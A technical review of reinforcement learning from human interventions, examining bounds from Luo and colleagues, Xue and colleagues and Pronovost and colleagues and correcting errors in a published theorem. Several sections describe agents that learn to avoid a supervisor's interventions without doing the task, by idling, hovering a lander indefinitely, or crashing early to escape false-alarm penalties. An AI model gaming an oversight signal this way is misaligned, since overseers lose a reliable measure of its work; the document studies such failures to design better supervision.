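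The argument assumes the intervention rule is fixed. Suppose instead that the supervisor starts with a tolerance of 0.5 and relaxes it to 1 after 100 steps in which nothing unacceptable happens. Working slowly for 100 steps and then idling forever is then one of the policies that draw the fewest interventions. This policy earns about 32 and loses 68, whereas the original tolerance limited the loss to 50.

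Finally, β has to be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the supervisor interrupts every action half the time, so interventions carry no information. Below 0.5, the supervisor interrupts acceptable actions more often than unacceptable ones, and training on the signal steers the agent towards Idle and Break. Above 0.5, the exact value of β doesn't affect the bound, because random errors at the same rate on every acceptable action don't change which policies rank highest.

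### Training that stops short of the maximum

The reliability of the supervisor matters again once we allow for imperfect training. Each unacceptable step costs the agent 2β − 1 in expected non-intervention reward. If its proxy return is x below the maximum, it spends x/(2β − 1) discounted steps on unacceptable actions. Writing G for the largest value gap of any action,

V^ref(μ) − V^π(μ) ≤ δ/(1 − γ) + (G − δ) · x/(2β − 1)

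With Work as the reference, δ = 0.5 and G = 6, an agent whose proxy return is 1 below the maximum can lose up to 56 in value when β = 0.95. When β = 0.55, it can lose up to 105, because the signal hardly distinguishes a breakage from honest work, so ten discounted steps of breaking things can lower the proxy return only slightly.

Luo and colleagues also bound the amount of data needed to come within a given distance of the highest proxy return, and this bound is of the same order as the one for learning from the task reward itself. But it concerns the proxy return, so if the supervisor's β is close to 0.5, the designers would have to require a much smaller shortfall in that return before they could infer much about performance on the task.

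An experiment on a 6 by 6 grid tested whether the method works when approximation is not an issue. The agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. Each cell on a chosen route had a task reward between −0.1 and 0, and every other cell had one between −1 and −0.1. The agent had no access to these rewards. In each round, a simulated supervisor with a value-based rule produced five trajectories with interventions, and the learner used only the intervention labels to solve for the best policy exactly, by value iteration. Over 20 rounds, the learned values became high along the route and low elsewhere. As expected, they differed from the true values, because they measure future interventions and not future task reward. But the learned policy matched the best one all the way from start to goal.

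The result confirms that exact maximisation can recover a route nobody described to the learner. But the case is favourable, because the designers chose the rewards so that a good policy has to follow the route precisely. A supervisor with a small tolerance for lost value therefore intervenes on all but a very few policies, and those few are good.

### The theorem as published

The theorem fails because the supervisor in the original formula compares the agent with the expert's own action, valued by the reference policy's standard, rather than with the reference policy.

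Suppose the reference is Work, the expert policy is Idle, and δ = 0.1. This supervisor knows the value of work but would only idle if it took control. The expert's action is worth 99, so the supervisor objects only to actions worth less than 98.9, and Break is the only such action. Both the reference and the expert policy pass the test, as the theorem requires. An agent that always idles also passes, and it loses 100. The theorem gives a limit of 10, because the first term is 0 when the reference is optimal and the second is 0.1 × 1/0.01.

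For the rule as written, what does follow from the performance difference lemma is a weaker bound:

V^ref(μ) − V^π̃(μ) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · average of [ δ + value gap of the expert's action ],

where the average runs over the states the agent visits. In the example this is 110, which is consistent with the loss of 100. The expert's skill has come back into the guarantee through the second part of the bracket. If the clumsy operator of a robot arm steps in only when their own next move would be better, the arm can go on missing.

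The counterexample does not apply to the proof, because the proof uses a different trigger. In the proof, the supervisor objects if the agent's action falls more than δ short of the reference policy's action by the reference's values, or more than δ short of the expert's action by the expert's values. Idle triggers the first condition, since its gap of 1 is well above 0.1. But the theorem also assumes that the supervisor never objects to the expert policy, which is a strong assumption with this trigger. By the performance difference lemma, an expert policy that never triggers the first condition can be at most δ/(1 − γ) worse than the reference. In the example, a deterministic expert policy must always work. The theorem therefore excludes most supervisors who judge well but act badly, and the method is meant for these people.

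The problem goes away if the trigger doesn't depend on the expert, because the derivation from the reference policy alone needs no assumption about how well the supervisor would do the task. This supports Luo and colleagues' central idea that good timing can make up for poor corrections, but only for supervisors who don't use their own ability as the standard for intervening.

Several smaller errors in the paper are easier to repair:

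- The proof limits the absolute difference between the agent's value and the reference's, so the agent could not be much better than the reference either. That is false. With Slow as both reference and expert and δ = 0.1, the supervisor accepts Work, and an agent that always works beats the reference by 50, where the proof allows a difference of 10. The theorem needs only the limit on how much worse the agent can be.
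- The proof writes the value at the start as an average over all the states a policy visits, and then compares averages taken over the states of two different policies as if the states were the same. The performance difference lemma avoids this by using only the agent's own states.
- An example meant to show that the bound is tight has a sign the wrong way round. It has two actions worth 1 and 0, and policies that choose the good action with some probability. The agent should choose it with probability δ less than the reference, but the paper adds δ. With a reference at 0.9, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the paper's agent would choose the good action every time and lose nothing, while the formula gives a loss of 20. Subtracting δ puts the agent at 0.8, with a loss of exactly 20.
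- A lemma in the appendix (E.1) describes the set of maximising policies as shrinking when the tolerance rises. Its proof shows that the set grows, and the proof has the right direction. In the example with Work as the reference, the supervisor accepts only Work at a tolerance of 0.1, Slow as well at 0.5, and Idle as well at 1.

None of these slips affects the one-sided bound against the reference. The paper by Luo and colleagues appeared at ICLR 2024, and its proceedings page lists no correction.

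### The comparison with DAgger

From the same analysis Luo and colleagues derive a corollary for DAgger, the method that collects the expert's corrections and copies them:

V⋆(μ) − V^π̃(μ) ≤ V⋆(μ) − V^exp(μ) + δε/(1 − γ)

In this bound for DAgger, ε counts only disagreements with the expert. The bound includes the expert's shortfall, while the main theorem includes the smaller of the expert's shortfall and the reference policy's. The paper therefore concludes that learning from interventions is at least as good as DAgger.

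A smaller upper bound on one method's loss doesn't mean that its actual loss is smaller. The order of the bounds can also reverse, because the main theorem uses the larger of the agent's rates of disagreement with the expert and with the reference. Suppose a robot can do a job equally well with either arm, the reference uses the left, and both the expert and the agent use the right. The agent never disagrees with the expert, so the corollary's bound on its loss is 0 if the expert is optimal. But the agent always disagrees with the reference, so the main theorem allows a loss of up to 100δ.

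The corollary also doesn't describe DAgger, because its π̃ maximises the non-intervention reward, with the expert as the reference, and DAgger never maximises that reward. Ross and colleagues proved a guarantee of similar form for DAgger, an extra cost of about uTε, with the number of steps T in place of 1/(1 − γ). But their u, the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost, depends on the task and the expert, whereas δ depends on how strict the supervisor is. A strict supervisor can keep δ small even in a task where a single mistake would be disastrous. The evidence for preferring learning from interventions to DAgger with a poor expert therefore has to come from the simulations, where the difference was large.

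### Different actions and worse actions

A supervisor could also step in whenever the agent acts differently than the supervisor would, without estimating value. This test is easier to apply because the supervisor doesn't have to predict what happens later. But it rules out harmless differences and even improvements.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare the two kinds of trigger. Their supervisor is another policy, which they call the teacher, and it takes control when the trigger fires. The action-based trigger fires when the agent gives too low a probability, on average, to the actions the teacher would take. The value-based trigger fires when

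V^teacher(s) − E[ Q^teacher(s, a) ] > δ,

with the average over the agent's choice of a. This is the tolerance rule with the teacher as its own reference.

The paper illustrates the difference between the action-based and value-based triggers with a car behind a slow vehicle. The agent tries to overtake, but the cautious teacher would stay behind. With the action-based trigger, the teacher takes control every time, so the car never overtakes. With the value-based trigger, the teacher lets the agent overtake as long as the expected return is high enough.

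The example of the agent that can work, work slowly, idle or break something shows when each trigger is preferable. In the table, the supervisor follows each rule without error, and the agent avoids every intervention.

| Reference | Trigger | Actions that pass | Possible task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Any different action | Work | 100 |
| Work | Value gap above 0.5 | Work, Slow | 50 to 100 |
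| Slow | Any different action | Slow | 50 |
| Slow | Value gap above 0.1 | Work, Slow | 50 to 100 |
| Slow | Value gap above 0.5 | Work, Slow, Idle | 0 to 100 |

Intervening whenever the agent's action differs from the reference's is safest when the reference is excellent, but it limits the agent to the reference's level when the reference is mediocre. Intervening only when an action loses too much value lets the agent do better than a mediocre reference. But if the tolerance is too loose, the agent can also do much worse than that reference, which a strict comparison of actions would have prevented.

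For the value-based trigger, Xue and colleagues use the performance difference lemma to show that agent and teacher together, taking turns at the controls, earn at least

J(teacher) − (1 − w) · δ/(1 − γ),

where J is the expected return and w is a weighted share of the time the teacher spends in control. Their weights depend on how much the two policies differ, and with those weights the inequality can fail. It holds if w is simply the discounted share of steps under the teacher's control, and the paper's appendix also states the safe version without the factor 1 − w.

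This guarantee applies to the shared policy, and the agent could do much worse on its own if the teacher often has to intervene. The paper separately bounds this difference, and the bound shrinks as the teacher intervenes less. When interventions stop, the agent's policy and the shared policy are the same, and the guarantee becomes the one already derived for an agent that takes only acceptable actions.

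For the action-based trigger, they show that the shared policy's return differs from the teacher's by at most a term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². They interpret the upper bound as a limit on what the agent can achieve with a poor teacher. But at γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the term contains a factor of about 14,000, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 100. The bound is therefore almost uninformative unless the teacher is nearly always in control or the two policies are nearly identical. The overtaking example is better evidence for the limit than the theorem is.

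Xue and colleagues trained agents in a driving simulator on 100 road scenes, using teachers of high, medium and low ability, and tested them on 50 other scenes. The agent trained with the value-based trigger reached a similar level of performance within 200,000 steps under all three teachers. It also crashed and left the road less often during training than agents trained with two older methods. One of these, EGPO, uses an action-based trigger, and the other intervenes when the choice of action matters a great deal in the current state, whatever the agent intends to do. The medium and low teachers clearly limited the agents trained with both older methods. The value-based teacher soon rarely intervened, whereas the EGPO teacher kept intervening at a high rate because the agent kept acting differently from the teacher.

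These methods differ in more than the trigger, so a better test is the researchers' own algorithm with an action-based trigger and nothing else changed. That agent performed poorly. The exception was one of the simpler simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum, where EGPO did best. The pendulum has a single control, and the best action is usually close to the teacher's, so a trigger that keeps the agent near the teacher does little harm. EGPO struggled on two tasks with hopping and walking robots. It also did very badly with one teacher whose choices were less random than the others', which left the agent less room to differ.

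Part of the success comes from the task reward, which an agent trained only on interventions lacks. Xue and colleagues use this reward to estimate the teacher's values during 50,000 warm-up steps and then to train the agent, adding a penalty just before each intervention. In the overtaking example, the trigger only permits the manoeuvre, while the reward for speed and distance gives the agent a reason to attempt it. The researchers warn that the method may not work without such a reward. If the agent learned only from interventions, neither overtaking nor staying behind would be penalised, and it might settle on either.

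## Interventions that become likelier as mistakes cost more

A supervisor with a fixed tolerance treats all the lapses below it alike. A supervisor could instead respond by degrees, seldom stepping in over a small mistake and nearly always over a serious one. The proportional supervisor, whose signal ranks every policy correctly in the four-action example, is the simplest case. The probability of intervention is a fixed multiple of the value gap:

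φ(s, a) = c · [V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a)]

The constant c can be at most 1 divided by the largest value gap, because no probability exceeds 1. A person can follow the proportional rule without calculating anything. If a supervisor's tolerance drifts from moment to moment and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 6, a mistake with a value gap of 1 exceeds it one time in six, so c = 1/6.

### The count of interventions as a measure of lost return

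By the performance difference lemma, the return a policy loses is the expected discounted sum of its value gaps. Multiplying every gap by c multiplies the total by c, so

expected discounted number of interventions = c · [V⋆(μ) − V^π(μ)]

One policy therefore draws fewer interventions than another exactly when it earns more task return. With c = 1/6, this holds for the agent that can work, work slowly, idle or break something. Always working slowly loses 50 in task return and draws an intervention on one step in twelve, or 8.3 over 100 discounted steps, which is a sixth of the loss. Always idling loses 100 and draws 16.7 interventions, and always breaking things loses 600 and draws 100.

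The equation treats an intervention as a penalty that changes nothing else. But an emergency stop also prevents the agent from making more mistakes in that episode. Suppose one agent breaks something on its first step and would then work properly forever, while another always works slowly. The first is certain to be stopped at once and has a proxy return of −1 (on the scale of 0 and −1), while the second has a proxy return of about −0.90. The proxy ranks the slow agent higher, although it loses 50 and the other loses only 6. A takeover can distort the count in a similar way if it moves the agent out of a state where it would have kept losing return. In both cases, the best policies are still the only ones that maximise the proxy, because only they avoid intervention completely.

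### Potential-based shaping

The proportional rule differs greatly from the task reward once actions have delayed consequences. Suppose a car on an open road can drive normally for a reward of 1 or speed for a reward of 2. Speeding puts it in a ditch for the next ten steps, where it earns nothing, and then it returns to the road. With γ = 0.99, the road has a value of 100 and the start of the ditch has a value of 90.4, so speeding has an action value of 2 + 0.99 × 90.4 = 91.5 and a value gap of 8.5. The supervisor therefore intervenes only when the car speeds, even though the task reward for speeding is twice that for driving normally.

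The two signals agree about policies because they differ by potential shaping. With the optimal value V⋆ as the potential Φ, the shaped reward is on average

r(s, a) + γ E[V⋆(s′)] − V⋆(s) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s),

which is the value gap with its sign reversed. This quantity is also known as the advantage of the action. Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies, also proved a converse, set out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Apart from rescaling the reward, no other addition that depends on the transition is safe in every environment. Shaping lowers every policy's return by the average of Φ over the starting states, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows.

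Φ does not have to be V⋆, or even a good estimate of it. The ranking survives under any intervention rule of the form

φ(s, a) = b − c · ( r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) ),

as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and the process never ends. The table compares two supervisors of the car. One responds to the value gap, and the other is short-sighted and responds only to the immediate task reward, which amounts to setting Φ to 0 everywhere.

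| Supervisor | Driving | Speeding | Each step in the ditch | Interventions if the car always drives | Interventions if it speeds whenever it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap × 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 − 0.1 × task reward | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 18.1 |

Speeding lowers the return by 80.9 and leads to a tenth as many extra interventions, 8.1, under both supervisors. The short-sighted supervisor never intervenes when the car speeds, but the agent learns from the interventions that happen in the ditch. This works only if the agent itself looks far enough ahead. An agent that always picked the action with the lowest immediate risk of intervention would keep landing in the ditch under the short-sighted supervisor, though it would drive well under the other.

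Under a fixed tolerance, errors in the supervisor's estimates of value can lower the agent's return at every step. When interventions become likelier as mistakes get worse, these errors cancel, provided that the supervisor has a fixed estimate for each state and uses it both when the agent enters the state and when it leaves. If the supervisor overestimates the value of being in the ditch, it is too lenient when the car enters the ditch and equally too strict when the car returns to the road.

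Accurate foresight still makes learning easier. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that Ng and colleagues recommended V⋆ as a potential because it leaves "a particularly easy value function to learn". With this potential, the best achievable shaped return is 0 in every state, so an agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. In Knox and colleagues' tests on 100 simulated grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the advantage as its reward than with the true reward.

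### Mediocre references

With V^ref as the potential, the same argument covers a supervisor who judges the agent against a mediocre reference policy. Some value gaps are then negative, so the supervisor needs a baseline rate b from which to come down. The expected discounted number of interventions is then

b/(1 − γ) + c · [V^ref(μ) − V^π(μ)]

Only the last term depends on the agent's policy, so the reference doesn't affect the ranking, however poor it is. In the four-action example with Slow as the reference, c = 1/6 requires a baseline of at least 1/12. The last column shows the results when the supervisor has no baseline and never intervenes if the gap is negative.

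| Action | Value gap against Slow | Probability with a baseline of 1/12 | Probability cut off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Idle | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Break | 5.5 | 1 | 11/12 |

The baseline gives the same probabilities as a supervisor who uses Work as the reference. With the cut-off, Work and Slow tie, so an agent that maximises the proxy can earn anything from 50 to 100.

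The cut-off can also discourage an improvement that starts with an apparent mistake. Suppose a cautious reference driver would pull back in after pulling out to overtake, so pulling out counts as a loss of 1 by that driver's standard, and completing the manoeuvre then gains 3. Ignoring the discount, overtaking leaves the agent 2 better off. With c = 1/6, overtaking lowers the expected number of interventions by 1/3 if there is a baseline, but raises it by 1/6 if there is a cut-off, so the agent with the cut-off learns to stay behind.

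The version with the cut-off is more realistic, since it would be odd to interrupt ordinary competent driving occasionally just so that excellent driving can be interrupted less. It still provides a useful guarantee. Setting negative gaps to zero can only raise the number of interventions, so the agent's shortfall against the reference is at most the number of interventions divided by c. An agent that is never interrupted is therefore at least as good as the reference, whereas with a fixed tolerance it could fall short by up to δ/(1 − γ).

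A baseline also causes problems when episodes can end. Suppose a robot needs 20 more steps to finish a job, with a 2 per cent chance of intervention on each step even if it does everything right. Abandoning the job ends the episode at once, with a 32 per cent chance of intervention. Finishing then leads to 0.4 interventions on average and giving up leads to 0.32, so if the reward is −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, the robot learns to give up. The potential must also be zero once an episode has ended, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. V⋆ meets that condition automatically, but a potential based on a supervisor's hopes may not if the supervisor is relieved whenever the machine stops.

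Knox and colleagues found the same weakness when they used a learned estimate of the advantage as a reward. If the estimated advantages around some loop of behaviour add up to a positive number, the agent repeats the loop forever, and if every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the episode even when it should continue. They compared this agent with one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better.

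### Roughly proportional interventions

Suppose now that the supervisor is only roughly proportional, so that φ(s, a) differs from c times the value gap by at most η for every state and action. Over a whole run, a policy's expected discounted number of interventions then differs from c times its lost return by at most η/(1 − γ). The best policy loses nothing, so it draws at most η/(1 − γ) interventions, and a policy π̃ that maximises the proxy draws no more than that. Allowing for the error a second time, when converting π̃'s interventions back into lost return, gives

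V⋆(μ) − V^π̃(μ) ≤ 2η/(c(1 − γ))

With c = 1/6 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 1,200η. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of 100, the supervisor's probabilities must be correct to within 0.83 percentage points. Estimating a probability of 1/6 with a standard error of 0.83 points takes 2,000 observations of the same action in the same state. If the error is ten times larger, at 1/12, the supervisor might interrupt Work, Slow and Idle each one time in twelve. The bound is then 100, and an agent that always idles does lose 100, so no smaller bound holds in general.

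The requirement becomes much stricter if a disaster is possible. If breaking something had a task reward of −500 instead of −5, its value gap would be 501, and c could be no more than 1/501. The supervisor would then have to interrupt idling once in 501 steps, with an error of no more than 0.01 percentage points for the same guarantee. The obvious fix is to use a larger c and cap the probability at 1. Setting c = 2 gives rule B, under which the supervisor stops everything except Work.

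Pronovost and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that pursues a slightly wrong reward within the least-interrupted set. If that reward is wrong by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε per step, plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The logarithm appears because their training method also rewards randomness. With four actions it is 1.39, which is more than the 1 per step that separates working from idling.

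If a designer needs only the best policy to win, intervening too often on bad actions does no harm. It is enough for the supervisor to intervene with probability at least k times the value gap, for some k above zero, and to interrupt the best policy with probability at most η on each step. By the same argument, the maximiser then loses at most η/(k(1 − γ)). With k = 1/6 and a 1 per cent chance of interrupting good work, that is 6 out of 100. The supervisor must still respond to small mistakes some of the time. Under rule A, nobody ever interrupts idling, so no positive k satisfies the condition.

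### A condition for moving towards the expert

These guarantees concern the end of training. Pronovost and colleagues also ask whether a single small update moves the agent in the right direction. They measure its distance from the expert by

Λ(π) = Σₛ d^E(s) · KL[ π_E(s) ‖ π(s) ],

where d^E(s) is the share of time the expert policy π_E spends in state s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the agent has the same action probabilities as the expert and grows as the agent gives less probability to what the expert does. The agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, a bonus for randomness that makes its probabilities respond smoothly to changes in reward. Their Theorem 2 gives the effect on Λ of a small change in the reward for one state-action pair:

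∂Λ/∂r(s, a) = (1/α) · [ d^π(s, a) − d^E(s, a) ]

Penalising a state-action pair therefore brings the agent closer to the expert if the agent visits that pair more often than the expert does, and pushes it away if the expert visits it more often. For a whole intervention rule, we multiply each difference in visit frequency by φ(s, a) and add up the results. This gives the agent's intervention rate minus the rate the expert would have under the same rule. To first order, then, training on interventions moves the agent towards the expert whenever the supervisor would interrupt the expert less often than the agent. In principle, designers can check this by putting the expert at the controls while the same supervisor watches.

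Under rule C, the condition can hold at first and then fail. The supervisor always stops Break and stops Work one time in ten. Suppose the expert always works, and the agent works 70 per cent of the time and takes each of the other actions 10 per cent of the time. The agent's rate of intervention is 0.17 and the expert's would be 0.10, so the first updates help. With α = 1 and penalties that accumulate over repeated updates, the share of Work rises to 73 per cent and the share of Break falls to 2.7 per cent. At that point the agent is interrupted as rarely as the expert would be, and further training makes it work less and less. Under rule A, the updates never become harmful, but they stop too early. Once Break has disappeared, the agent still idles 11 per cent of the time, slightly more than when it started.

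A supervisor can often see where a machine is but not what commands its software has just issued. If the probability of intervention depends only on the state, the same result holds for the share of time spent in each state (Lemma 6 in the same paper). Interventions help if they occur in states the agent visits more often than the expert does, which may explain why a crude signal such as "the robot is in the road" can improve a policy. Such a supervisor cannot help when good and bad actions lead to the same states, as in the single-state example.

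### Whether human feedback behaves like an advantage

The experiments on this question asked people to rate or compare behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about interventions. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, it always took the acceptable but roundabout route.

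Participants gave the first step of that round a median rating of 24 (mean 9.8) if they had previously seen bad behaviour, −23.5 (mean −18.3) if they had seen acceptable behaviour, and −18 (mean −10.8) if they had seen good behaviour. The step was the same for all three groups, so the ratings depended on what participants had seen before. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage over the agent's current policy, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). In the four-action example, working slowly has an advantage of 0.5 for an agent that otherwise idles and −0.5 for one that otherwise works.

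The fit is imperfect because the group that had seen acceptable behaviour punished the dog in the third round, even though the dog's behaviour had not changed and the advantage was therefore zero. People may compare an agent with what they think it should have learned by now.

If supervisors did judge every agent against its own habits, the non-intervention reward would fail as a proxy for the intended task. A policy's advantages over itself average zero in every state, so an agent that always idles would draw interventions at the same baseline rate as one that always works. The individual judgements would still show which actions improve on current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm on this idea. It makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after punishment, instead of trying to maximise total praise. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient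 Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant converges if feedback equals the advantage over the current policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), trainers could give only −1, 0 or 1, which conveys the direction of the advantage but not its size.

There is also evidence that people take lost value into account when they compare behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tests two explanations of why someone prefers one short stretch of behaviour to another. They may be comparing partial return, which is the reward collected during the stretch, or regret, which is the sum of its value gaps. A car speeding towards a wall has lost no reward yet, so someone judging by partial return would prefer it to a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Someone judging by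 regret would prefer the scraped car.

Participants learned a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, including its rewards, and the 50 who showed that they understood it gave 1,812 preferences. Regret predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is modest, equivalent to raising the typical probability (a geometric mean) given to the actual choice from 54 to 57 per cent. But the game was a hard test for regret, because the researchers had designed it so that participants often couldn't tell what the best move was. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the stretch that ended in a better position relative to where it began, which partial return cannot explain.

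A common objection is that regret assumes too much knowledge, because the evaluator must know or estimate how much worse an action is than the best one. *SP3O* (2026) therefore proposes a model between partial return and regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defends the comparison with the best alternative, but also describes how a preference between two unfinished attempts can reverse when the evaluator expects a worse continuation. Two people with different expectations could then give opposite answers about the same behaviour.

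An agent can learn the wrong reward if it makes a wrong assumption about how people evaluate its behaviour. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people choose by partial return, but the agent assumes they choose by advantage and learns a reward that conflicts with their preferences. Training on interventions is less vulnerable to this mistake if the agent maximises the long-run signal, because a supervisor who responds to immediate reward and one who responds to lost value can both rank its policies correctly. This holds only if each supervisor's rate of intervention stays proportional to the quantity they respond to, and ratings and pairwise choices reveal little about when a person would intervene.

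## Avoiding intervention without doing the task

A supervisor can judge every action correctly and still supervise only part of the task. Under rule A, the supervisor stops only Break, so an agent that always idles never triggers an intervention. Real supervisors may be similar. Pronovost and colleagues point out that a person can be quick to intervene when safety is at stake and much more relaxed otherwise. An agent trained to avoid that person's interventions learns what is dangerous, but not necessarily what the designers want it to achieve.

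### A lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues produced this failure in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a spacecraft fires its engines to come down gently on a landing area. They trained an optimal policy on the task reward and plotted its flights to find regions of the state space that it never entered. They wrote rules that stop the episode when the agent enters such a region. One rule forbids fast descents close to the ground. Others depend on the craft's horizontal flight, and in some experiments breaking any one rule triggered a stop. The optimal policy never triggers a stop, so the rules exclude nothing that the task requires, but they also don't require the craft to land.

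Agents trained on interventions alone avoided the stops by staying away from the ground. Their behaviour also varied greatly between training runs, as expected when many policies tie for the maximum. The researchers' own method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), keeps the agent close to its prior policy as well as training it on interventions. Agents trained with RIFT avoided the stops and landed, though under the horizontal rules they sometimes crashed into the ground, because those rules don't cover crashes.

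In another experiment, the forbidden descent speeds overlapped partly or fully with the expert's. The agents trained only on interventions again stayed in the air. The RIFT agents descended more slowly than both the expert and the prior policy, and some circled back to try again if their first attempt failed. Forbidding the expert's way of doing a task can therefore still leave other good ways to do it.

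The main experiments used a fixed tolerance instead of hand-written rules. The simulated supervisor stopped the agent whenever the value gap exceeded 5 for interventions of low informativeness, 3 for medium and 1 for high. A flight counted as a success if its total reward was at least 200.

A rough calculation suggests why these thresholds matter. If landing has a value of about 200 from the craft's current position, hovering for one step first delays the landing and so reduces that value by 1 per cent at γ = 0.99, or 2, ignoring fuel. A supervisor with a tolerance of 3 or 5 would allow this on every step, while one with a tolerance of 1 would object. The game's actual reward is more complicated, but the results fit this pattern. Training on interventions alone worked well when the interventions were highly informative, and got worse as they became less so.

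RIFT did better throughout, and its advantage was largest when the interventions were least informative and the prior policy was good. In two sets of baseline runs for tests of delayed and noisy supervision, RIFT agents landed in 99 per cent of attempts. Agents trained on interventions alone landed in 62 and 66 per cent, each with a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

The results were similar for two simulated walking machines. In Half Cheetah, where the task is to run forward, the agent trained on interventions alone bounced up and down while advancing slowly, and the RIFT agent travelled faster. As with working slowly in the four-action example, no single step of a slow gait loses enough to trigger a stop. In Bipedal Walker, where success meant a total reward of at least 300, RIFT also did better across the thresholds.

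Pronovost and colleagues call their baseline RLIF, but it differs somewhat from the RLIF system of Luo and colleagues. The baseline is RIFT's own algorithm without the link to the prior policy, and its supervisor only stops episodes, whereas the supervisor in Luo and colleagues' system could take over and steer the agent into useful states. The experiments therefore isolate what an agent can learn from the timing of interventions, but they may underestimate what it could learn from a supervisor who can take control.

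### How the end of an episode changes the proxy

Landing ends an episode and hovering doesn't. That difference alone can decide which of the two an agent prefers. Adding a constant k to the reward on every step adds

k · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. When a policy can affect T, a positive constant therefore favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones, and the choice between rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of 0 and −1 can change which policy is best.

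The first two rows of the table compare finishing with hovering when nobody intervenes. In the last two rows, the supervisor takes over by mistake on 5 per cent of acceptable steps and catches 95 per cent of crashes. The episode continues after a takeover but ends after a crash.

| Behaviour | Return with rewards of 1 and 0 | Return with rewards of 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in 10 steps | 9.6 | 0 |
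| Hover for 1,000 steps | 100 | 0 |
| Correct route of 100 steps, with false alarms | 60.2 | −3.2 |
| Crash on the first step | 0.05 | −0.95 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the agent earns ten times as much by hovering as by finishing. With rewards of 0 and −1, it has no reason to do either. False alarms then bring repeated penalties, which the agent can escape by crashing. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, any correct route longer than about 21 steps has a larger expected penalty than an immediate crash. If every intervention ended the episode, the supervisor could interrupt the route only once, and the route's expected penalty would drop to 0.84, making it slightly preferable to crashing.

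Researchers have found both biases in imitation learning. Some imitation learning methods learn a reward from demonstrations, and many implementations wrongly give the end of an episode a value of zero. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for this error. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of 1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards long or short episodes does well on one test and badly on the other.

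The biases also appear in larger tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested GAIL, a method that rewards an agent for behaviour a classifier can't distinguish from an expert's. With positive rewards, the agent failed every task and every episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but if there were other ways, the agent tended to take them and its success rate fell.

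*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes a correction that treats the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and has its own reward. For an agent trained on interventions, the natural choice seems to be a reward of 1 per step, since nobody needs to intervene after the agent finishes. Finishing in 10 steps is then worth 100, the same as hovering, so the correction removes the bias against finishing but gives the agent no reason to prefer it. The designers could give a landed craft more reward than a hovering one, or a crashed craft less, but they would then be supplying part of the task reward themselves.

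How the learner handles an emergency stop also matters. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the simulation toolkit used in the lander experiments, distinguishes termination from truncation. After termination, the agent can earn no more reward. Truncation cuts off an episode that could have continued, usually at a time limit. The learner should therefore still count the estimated value of the next state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends this for any early ending whose cause lies outside the environment. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from doing so in Half Cheetah, whose episodes run for 1,000 steps. Since no gait ends an episode early, an incentive to prolong the episode can't explain the slow bouncing seen there.

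An emergency stop comes from outside the environment, so Pronovost and colleagues treat it as truncation. Writing e for 1 if the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise, the two possible training targets at a stop are:

- termination: −e
- truncation: −e + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state.

One experiment ran RIFT on Lunar Lander with the intervention penalty always set to zero. The agent should have kept its prior policy, but when stops were treated as termination, it learned to avoid interventions anyway and its success rate collapsed.

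The paper's explanation is that a stop prevents the agent from collecting other rewards it would have earned. But in RIFT's exact objective, the agent loses no reward by following the prior policy, so an early end should make no difference when the penalty is zero. The pressure to avoid stops probably comes from the practical algorithm, which also gives a bonus for randomness and automatically adjusts the bonus's size. A steady bonus acts like the constant k, and a stop ends it.

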